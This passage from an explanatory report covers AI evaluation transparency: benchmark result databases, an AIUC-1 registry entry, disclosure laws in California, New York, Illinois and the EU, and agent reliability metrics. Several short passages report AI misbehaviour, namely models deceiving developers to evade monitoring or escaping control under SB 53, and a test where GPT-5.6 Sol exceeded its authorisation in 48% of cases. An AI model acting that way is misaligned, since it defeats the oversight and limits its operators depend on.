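The project team checked samples of 200 names of each type by hand. The software was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. The team had refined its rules on the same collection of data, so accuracy on new names may be lower. If the software merges two different benchmarks, their scores can look like conflicting results on one test. If it splits one benchmark into two, a score that two organisations reported can look as if it came from only one.

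Once the names match, every score gets a position in a five-level hierarchy. *Evaluation Cards* uses the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH as its example:

| Level | What it identifies | GPT-5's score of 0.994 |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | A particular set of items with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
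| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

This shows that "MATH" means MATH-500 here, and that the score comes through Artificial Analysis rather than from OpenAI. But the five levels don't identify the run. Elsewhere, the paper reports GPT-5 scores on MATH-500 from three organisations, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%, with the highest from Artificial Analysis. The score in the example is 99.4%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The 98.9% may be an average of Artificial Analysis's scores at several effort settings, since the project averages an organisation's scores across setups when it compares organisations. A reader would need the settings and identifier of each run to check this.

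### The four signals

Evaluation Cards adds four automatic checks, called signals, to the scores. The reproducibility signal warns readers if the record lacks the temperature or the maximum reply length. For tests of agents, it also requires the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits. This is a low bar for ordinary tests. Temperature and maximum reply length would not have explained the gap between GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores with different harnesses. On its website, the project now asks developers for a longer list that includes the reasoning budget, the harness and its version, how the harness handles long histories, and the number of attempts.

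The completeness signal is the average share of 28 fields, including purpose, scoring rule and known limitations, that the project has for a benchmark. Provenance shows whether a score comes from the developer or someone else, whether anyone else has reported the same result, and which risks the benchmark is associated with.

The comparability signal warns readers if scores for the same model, benchmark and metric are too far apart:

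(highest score − lowest score) ÷ (highest possible score − lowest possible score) > 0.05

The software applies this rule to one organisation's results under different setups and to results from different organisations. On a scale from 0 to 100, any gap of more than five points triggers the warning. The rule does not account for sampling error, so a difference of two questions triggers the warning on a 30-question test, while a difference of 20 questions on a 500-question test does not.

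### An audit of public results

The project applied the signals to 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Its main percentages are shares of different things:

| Finding | Counted over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic reproducibility field is missing | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric | 48,698, or 96.5% |
| Only one party reported a result | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark | 98.2% |
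| Several parties reported results, and at least one metric differs by more than 5% of its range | The remaining 1.8% of pairs, or about 900 | 7.2%, or about 65 |
| Scores from different organisations differ by more than 5% of the metric's range | 181 groups of scores on the same metric | 94, or 51.9% |

The 51.9% and the 7.2% have different denominators, so they don't contradict each other. There are only 181 metric groups for about 900 pairs, which suggests that in most pairs the organisations had no comparable scores on the same metric. Where a comparison was possible, about half of the groups had a large gap. These groups are too few and too unusual to show that half of all published scores would change if someone else repeated the test.

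Some of the gaps may also come from imprecise model names. The paper contrasts two scores for Llama 3.2 on the benchmark MMLU-Pro: 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit that helps maintain evaluation software. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and the paper doesn't specify one, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

The 96.5% figure is strong evidence that people can't repeat most of these tests from the database alone. It is weaker evidence that the original testers kept the settings secret, because a setting could be in an appendix that nobody copied into the record. For 180 pairs with results from both developers and outsiders, the developers' records contained none of the basic reproducibility fields, while the outsiders' records contained an average of 16.6% of them. The same caution applies to this gap, because outsiders' results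 may more often come from testing software that logs settings automatically.

The completeness figure needs even more care. The median benchmark scores 10.7%, equivalent to three of the 28 fields, but it probably has no Auto-BenchmarkCard, since only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a matching one. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a card average 93% and the others 11%. The low median therefore reflects the lack of these automatic descriptions more than how well creators documented their benchmarks.

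The audit covers only language models and overrepresents English-language benchmarks and the largest models. It includes only results that people contributed or software collected, so it is not a census of published results. Even for a heavily tested model, few results have the basic fields. GPT-5 has 213 results from 19 organisations, but only 11 of those results give both the temperature and the maximum reply length.

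The breakdown by subject also matters to the furniture shop, because the developer is the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. A buyer of an agent is therefore more likely to depend on the developer's own claims.

### Recording the settings automatically

Testers are more likely to publish their settings if software records them. UK AISI released such software, Inspect, for free in May 2024. Inspect runs tests, scores the replies and keeps detailed logs. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests, according to UK AISI. UK AISI created the collection with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, and it includes evaluations contributed by the community (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository*).

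Every Eval Ever has a converter for Inspect logs, so a tester who uses Inspect can turn a log into a standard record without copying the settings by hand, and can include the individual replies. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) presented the two organisations' work in September.

The website Hugging Face also builds on Inspect. Under a system it introduced in February, the owner of a benchmark publishes a test specification based on Inspect's format, and anyone can submit a score for a model. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) explains that each score has a history of changes and can link to its source, including an Inspect log. But a model's author can hide results, including unflattering ones.

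Tests of agents are harder to repeat because the tester has to recreate the agent's tools and working environment as well as the prompts. UK AISI has published some of its code and an engineering playbook with its methods, including how to isolate an agent from other computers. In November, *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) reported a test of six open models on engineering tasks that ran entirely on Hugging Face's computers. Rogge also published the code, which others can use to repeat the test if they have access to the tasks and can pay for the computing. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing all the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting repeated runs or most of the extra cost of agents.

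### From a registry entry to a model card

These projects trace benchmark scores, but a certificate in a registry can be much harder to trace, even for a product close to what the furniture shop wants. Ada, which sells AI customer-service agents, has an AIUC-1 certificate and an entry in the STAR Registry.

The Cloud Security Alliance's page for Ada, *Listings for Ada* (2025), is dated 22 July 2025 and shows an AIUC-1 badge. The full entry, *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* (2025), adds that the certificate is for AIUC-1 version 1.0 and that the entry was created or renewed the same day. The rest is a general description of the standard, according to which AIUC-1 certifies "a specific AI system or product". But the entry names only "Ada" and gives no product version, assessor, excluded features or test results.

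The certificate may have expired. AIUC-1 certificates last 12 months, so one issued in July 2025 would have expired in July 2026, and the entry shows no later renewal. AIUC may have renewed it without anyone updating the registry, so a buyer would have to ask AIUC or Ada. The buyer should also ask which release of the standard now applies, since AIUC has changed its requirements since version 1.0.

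On its *Trust and safety* page, Ada describes the assessment as an independent review with more than 3,400 tests across AIUC-1's six areas, but does not say how many the agent failed. Ada also says that it helped shape the standard and was the first customer-service company to earn the certificate. Its experience may have made the requirements more practical, but it also had an interest in requirements that its own product could meet. The registry entry does not mention Ada's role in shaping the standard.

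The next step is to find the underlying model's card, but a buyer can't tell from public information which card to read. Ada says it uses models from companies "such as OpenAI, Anthropic, and Cohere", but does not name the models or their versions. It also adopts new model versions after testing them itself, so the agent on sale today may use different models from the agent the assessors examined. An undated customer story from OpenAI names GPT-4 as the model behind Ada's product. GPT-4 has a system card from 2023, but the registry entry doesn't link GPT-4 to the agent that was certified two years later.

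Ada offers customers more documents through an online trust centre, including its certifications and summaries of attempts to break into its systems. A buyer could ask there for the AIUC-1 audit report and a list of the models in use. *Can I trust this AI agent?* (Johnson, 2025), an article by Ada's director of legal and privacy, describes a major social media platform that ran its own adversarial tests before buying the product, even though Ada already had the certificate.

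## What the law requires developers to publish

Ada chose what to publish on its website and in the STAR Registry. The largest AI developers have had less choice since January 2026, when California began requiring them to publish a report with each new frontier model. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027, and the EU has its own rules. These laws are unlikely to cover the furniture shop's vendor, which rents its model, but they may well cover the company that trained the model, whose long report is in the buyer's folder.

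### California's report at release

California's SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", which are companies or people that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

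Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on its use, none of which are test results.

A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by a model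 without meaningful human supervision, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. A developer can therefore comply without publishing anything about bias, invented statements or prompt injection, such as attacks on a shop's refund agent.

The law also leaves the level of detail to the developer. An invented summary might read:

> We assessed the model for help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and loss of control. It stayed below our thresholds in all three areas. One outside group took part in the tests.

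The law does not require developers to publish scores, the number of test items, the settings or a margin of error, so a developer could argue that these three sentences cover the assessments, the results and the outsiders' role. The sentences would score poorly under STREAM. SB 53 encourages developers to follow industry best practice but does not require it.

A developer can put the required information in a system card or model card instead of a separate report. For companies that already publish long cards, the law mostly makes it harder to stop publishing them. A large developer that now launched a model without any such document, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would risk a penalty of up to $1 million if the model exceeded the computing threshold.

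SB 53 also defines "frontier" models by a count of computing operations, so developers can't decide for themselves whether a model qualifies, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. But outsiders often can't check the count, because developers tend to keep it secret. Under the law, California's Department of Technology is supposed to consider this problem when it recommends changes to the definitions each year.

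Developers have more freedom over updates. A "substantially modified" model needs a new report, but each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. A model could therefore change enough to affect a customer's results without requiring a new report.

### Promises a state can enforce

SB 53 also requires each large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects. These subjects include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards tied to those thresholds, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased models. The framework describes a process, so it does not have to include evaluation results.

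A developer must follow its own framework, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. If a company promises to run a particular test before every release, skipping the test could break the law. A vague promise is safer for the company than a precise one, so companies have a reason to put fewer numbers in their frameworks. A company can also weaken a promise, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute criticised companies for dropping their pledges to pause development. The law would not have stopped them from doing so, but it would have made them explain the change.

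Frontier developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The ban extends beyond the required reports, so it could apply to a launch announcement. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish the basic report, but this clause sets no penalty if it doesn't. Even for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is only 0.2% of that revenue.

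### What only the state sees

The duty to publish a report begins when a developer makes a model available to others. Giving an outside group access mainly to evaluate the model doesn't count. A company that uses a powerful model only for its own work therefore doesn't have to publish a report on it. But a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

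Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include injuries caused by loss of control of a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count, so readers have to look for those findings in the system card. From January 2027, the office will publish annual reports that give only anonymous totals of incidents.

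SB 53 lets developers redact public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The law does not require anyone independent to compare the two versions.

### New York's list of developers

New York's law uses the same definitions as California's and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, requires the same frameworks and transparency reports. The governor signed the final version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A developer that sells the same model in both states can presumably use one report for both.

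The main addition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contacts. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. A new state office must publish a list of the companies that have filed.

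This creates another public registry, which lists developers. The Act does not require it to include their models or test results. A listing means that the company has filed its paperwork, not that the state has examined a model and found it acceptable.

The office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Large developers have until 1 January to register. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day, and failing to publish a required report can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The maximums in the earlier version were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster.

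New York's office can also consider extra reporting or publication requirements that would make AI safer or more transparent. For example, it could try to require that a summary of results state the model version and the number of test items. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power under SB 53.

### Illinois's yearly audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, copies much of the Californian text and adds an audit. From January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent third party once a year to check whether it complied with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. A company that becomes large later gets 90 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duty to publish a framework also does not take effect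 until 2028, while the state disclosure requirement begins in January 2027.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of public documents. The developer can require the auditor to read those versions on the developer's premises and take no notes or copies.

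The auditor does not have to test the model. If a developer's framework calls for a weak test, the auditor could confirm that the developer ran it and find full compliance. But the same section of the Act bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who takes that ban seriously would have to compare the published summary with the underlying results, which no outsider has to do under California's law.

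The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must describe any material departures from the law, the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. The developer also sends the state a redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider to see the full evidence. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 about two months after GPT-6 Astra, so customers may have moved to a newer model before an annual audit of the old one appears.

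A smaller addition, which could be more useful to researchers, requires large developers to provide their summaries of risk assessments and results in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". The Act does not specify a format or say which details to include. A database such as Every Eval Ever could collect the summaries automatically, but it could not recover scores or test settings that developers left out.

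| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | No separate start date; the Act takes effect in January 2027 |
| Further public record | None on each company | List of large developers | Audit report, with redactions, from 2028 |
| Time to report a safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

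The information on the Illinois penalties comes from a summary by Carahsoft, a government technology supplier. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these main penalties, so a customer who finds a developer's misleading summary would have to persuade that office to act.

### The EU's fuller reports

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's requirements by other means.

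The Model Documentation Form in the code's transparency chapter covers the model's properties, distribution, intended uses, training process, data, computing power and energy use, but has no heading for evaluation results. The form marks each item as intended for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. The AI Office and national authorities receive their items only on request. Signatories should consider publishing the information, but they don't have to.

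The furniture shop's vendor could benefit from this form even though the shop can't see it. Developers must give companies that integrate their models enough information to understand the models' abilities and limits. The vendor could use that information to choose tests for its agent, and the shop could ask what the vendor learned. The Act does require developers to publish one document, a summary of the content used for training, but it also contains no test results.

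The code's other main document, the Safety and Security Model Report, is much closer to a full evaluation record. It applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three American states. The developer normally sends the report to the AI Office before release. In it, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and describes its evaluations, safeguards and any outside assessments.

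The report must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection prevents a developer from picking only flattering examples. The examples would also help the office notice faulty grading or a model that had misunderstood the task, as Ansari and colleagues noticed with physics questions.

The public gets far less, because signatories publish only a summary of the report, and only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level, and the developer can remove material that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A developer doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe as, or safer than, one already assessed. A reader who finds no summary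 can't tell whether the developer broke its commitment or decided that publication was unnecessary.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, so the EU can punish a developer that withholds information much more severely than the American states can. But most of the information that developers can be fined for withholding is meant to be given to the authorities rather than published.

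### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is much narrower, but it requires numbers. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. An independent auditor must have examined the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website.

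For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 180 of 600 men and 100 of 400 women, the selection rates are 30% and 25%, and the ratio for women is 0.25 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.83. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 can comply by posting it. The posted figure might still help someone bring a discrimination claim under another law.

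Because the city prescribes the formula, readers can compare audits more easily than most results in system cards. The ratio does not measure whether the tool chooses suitable people, and a tool that picked candidates at random would score close to 1. An audit can also draw on other employers' data, so the posted ratios may not describe the employer's own applicants.

Few employers have posted anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit results from 18 and the required notices to candidates from 13. The 18 are fewer than 5% of the sample, but outsiders can't calculate a compliance rate because they don't know how many of the 391 used a covered tool. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgement, overrides it or counts for more than any other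 factor. An employer can therefore post nothing if it decides that its recruiters give the tool less weight than this.

Wright and colleagues call this ambiguous silence "null compliance". An employer that exempts itself does not have to tell anyone, so outsiders cannot distinguish an exemption from a violation or the absence of a tool. The EU avoided part of this problem by requiring providers to register even if they judge that their Annex III system is not high-risk.

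The city department in charge of enforcement relied mainly on complaints, but job applicants seldom know which software screened them. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the department had received only two complaints in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters did not reach the right place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

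The penalties are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day can count as a separate violation. The total could become large over a year, but only if the city notices the violation.

### Prediction tools in hospitals

Around the start of 2024, the US health department finalized a rule for developers of certified health record software. If they supply a predictive tool, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, the software must let users see 31 "source attributes". These include the tool's purpose, uses its developer warns against, the data behind it, and measures of its validity and fairness. The attributes resemble the fields of Mitchell and colleagues' original model card.

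The rule requires the developer to supply performance measures for test data from the same source as the training data. For test data collected elsewhere, the developer can mark the information as unavailable. A hospital would usually learn more from tests on outside data, because its own patients and record-keeping may differ from those of the hospital where the developer built the tool. But a doctor can still take an entry marked "unavailable" as a warning that nobody has reported such a test.

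Users see the attributes inside the software, so patients and researchers generally can't look them up. The public gets only a summary of how the developer manages the tool's risks. A developer that breaks the rules can lose the certification many hospitals need their software to have, rather than being fined.

In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements, which it called "model card" requirements, as part of a wider plan to reduce the burden on software developers. A hospital should check whether its supplier still has to provide the attributes, and can ask for them in its contract either way.

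### Federal tests with hidden criteria

The federal government also evaluates frontier models before they go on sale, but the public knows little about what it tests for. In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had requested the government's evaluation framework under freedom of information law and sued to obtain it. The government released 132 pages of records, almost entirely blacked out. The readable parts revealed little more than the names of two officials who took part in the discussions.

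Marcus is a critic of the policy, but the released pages are public, so readers can check his description. Protect Democracy was continuing its lawsuit and expected to agree on a schedule for further releases. Until the government publishes its criteria, a buyer who hears that a model has passed a federal review can't tell which risks the review covered or how well the model had to do. As with system cards, the risk of misuse justifies hiding test questions, but it hardly justifies hiding the list of subjects, the decision procedure or the type of evidence that would block a release. NIST, itself a government agency, advises evaluators in its draft guidance to share the details of their tests.

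Congress is considering three bills that would give federal testing a legal basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them in December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release, which would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, although the version introduced in July included model cards and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until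 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Results or descriptions of process

Of all these duties, only Local Law 144 requires specific numbers on a public website. The other laws give outsiders a summary, a description of procedures or nothing:

| Duty | What it produces | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 audit summary | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios | The public |
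| Health software attributes | Performance measures, some of them optional | The software's users |
| State transparency reports | Summaries of results on catastrophic risk, from large developers only | The public |
| EU model report | Detailed evaluations with examples | The AI Office; sometimes a summary for the public |
| State safety frameworks | Descriptions of process | The public |
| Illinois audit | A judgement on compliance | The public, with redactions |
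| New York disclosure statement | Ownership and contact details | The state; a list of filers for the public |

Lawmakers could prescribe a formula for hiring tools because they had chosen one property to measure, the difference in selection rates between groups. There is no equally settled measure of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. If a law named today's best benchmark, developers might soon have to report results on a test that every new model passes, or one whose answers had leaked into the training data.

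A law can require developers to publish basic facts about a test without choosing the test. The model version, number of items, settings, margin of error and the score that would change the conclusion are useful for any benchmark. STREAM already recommends reporting them, with an exception for dangerous details. New York's office could try to require these fields under its rulemaking power, and in Illinois they could form the contents of the machine-readable summaries.

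More detailed duties would still need enforcement. Local Law 144 has the clearest numbers of any law in the table, but the city missed most of the potential violations among the companies it checked.

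## What published results can say about reliability in use

The furniture shop needs an agent that handles refunds properly month after month, for customers who write in their own words. This is reliability, which NIST's AI Risk Management Framework defines as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that benchmark tests focus almost exclusively on accuracy, the average share of tasks a system gets right. That average doesn't show how long a system will work without failure, and it is measured under the test's conditions rather than the shop's.

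### Two agents that both score 70%

The vendor's agent passed about 70% of its refund trials, but two very different agents could produce that figure. Suppose each attempts the same 100 refund tasks five times. A "steady" agent passes the same 70 tasks every time and fails the other 30. An "erratic" agent has a 0.7 chance of passing any task on any run, so its chance of passing a given task all five times is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17.

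| Over five runs | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70% | About 70% |
| Tasks passed at least once | 70 | Nearly all 100 |
| Tasks passed every time | 70 | About 17 |

An evaluator who reported only the share of tasks passed at least once would rank the erratic agent far ahead.

The agents also need different remedies. The steady agent's vendor can study the 30 failures and, if they all involve discount codes, for example, send messages about discount codes to a person. The erratic agent's failures follow no such pattern, but its vendor could run it five times before paying anything and take the majority decision, which would be right about 84% of the time if the errors were independent. Repeated runs would not help the steady agent, because it makes the same errors each time.

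The length of time matters even for a much better agent. If it gets 99% of messages right and the shop receives 500 a month, the chance of a month without a mistake is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The shop therefore has to decide how many mistakes it can accept and what kinds.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They borrowed four dimensions from industries such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The version that Princeton University described to NIST in March covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. The later conference version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but not GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5. It also corrects a mistake in how outcome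 consistency was calculated, so it is the better one to cite.

The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and cancellations, and is much closer to the shop's needs. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

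Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They asked the agents to rate their own confidence after each task, and had an AI model check the transcripts for broken rules. These tests produced twelve metrics, each from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
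|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs passed |
| Consistency | Types of action | 1 − average difference between runs in how often the agent took each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps that must change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and similar measures |
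| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and accuracy, among tasks grouped by confidence |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
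| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity among tasks with a broken rule (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

The steady agent's outcome consistency is 1, because p is always 0 or 1. The erratic agent's is (2 × 0.7 − 1)², or 0.16, if the evaluator runs each task very many times. With only five runs, it would average about 0.33, because luck makes some tasks look more consistent than they are. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the metric means little without the agent's accuracy.

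Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and passes 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a shop decide which refunds a person should check. That requires good discrimination, which means the agent's confidence tends to be higher on tasks it passes than on tasks it fails.

Rabanser and colleagues combine the metrics into an overall score:

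reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) ÷ 3

Consistency is the average of the outcome, action and resource scores, with the two action metrics first averaged into one. Robustness is the average of its three metrics, and predictability is the Brier score alone. The researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a broken rule × average severity)

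A safety score that weights violations by severity can still hide a serious failure. An agent that does something highly harmful in 1% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that breaks a minor rule in 4%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes it as common for most of an agent's failures to be benign and a few to be catastrophic. A buyer should therefore ask for the number of violations at each level of severity.

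### Did reliability improve?

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier.

Outcome consistency remained low for every model, including the newest. Agents tended to choose similar types of action across runs but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

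The agents coped well with failed tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. This is a problem for a shop, where one customer may ask to "cancel my order" and another may write that they have changed their mind about the sofa. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than their predecessors.

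Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation across all the models was a wrong charge or refund, which is the mistake the furniture shop is worried about.

The findings on individual metrics are stronger evidence than the slow rise in the overall score. Most models were already near the maximum for tool faults and changed formats, which make up two-ninths of the overall score, so there was little room for improvement in that portion. The overall score also partly depends on accuracy. If two agents always report their true average success rate as their confidence, one at 70% and the other at 95%, their Brier scores are 0.79 and about 0.95, although neither can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Gains of 0.1 in reliability and 0.1 in accuracy can't be treated as equal either, because the two have no common unit.

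The robustness ratios also don't show whether an agent still passes the same tasks. If new wording makes it fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, its accuracy doesn't change and it scores a perfect 1.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, that they used one harness for each, and that the AI model that judged safety can make mistakes. They set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more reliable than they are at the settings that give the best accuracy. The sample of customer-service tasks is also small. If an agent scores 80% on 26 tasks and gets the same result each time it repeats a task, the standard error of its score is about 8 percentage points.

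### How much a test without failures can show

Suppose the vendor tests 300 refund messages and the agent makes no mistakes. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the answer is close to 3/n. With 300 trials, the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%, but at that rate 100,000 refund requests would produce 1,000 failures.

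| Independent trials with no failure | Failure rate that is still plausible | Failures in 100,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 10,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | About 1,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 100 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | About 10 |

These rates are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. The rule also assumes that the test messages are a random sample of those the shop will receive. As with margins of error, repeating a message adds less information than testing a new one. Five failure-free attempts at each of 60 messages may count as only 60 trials, which raises the limit to 5%.

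In its GPT-6 Astra announcement, OpenAI described a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. That is good evidence of an improvement even if the test was small, since a model with Sol's rate would get through ten trials without a violation only about once in 700 attempts. It is much weaker evidence that Astra's rate is close to zero, because a model with no violations scores 0% whether it was tested 30 times or 3,000.

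Industries that can tolerate very few failures cannot rely on this kind of testing alone. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To support that rate with failure-free tests, an airline would need three billion hours, or about 340,000 years with one aircraft. Engineers therefore also analyse how a system could fail. The US nuclear regulator, for example, models thousands of ways a reactor can go wrong. The furniture shop has a simpler protection if its payment software, rather than the AI agent, enforces a €100 limit, because no single refund can then exceed that amount, however the agent fails.

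### Leaked questions and saturated tests

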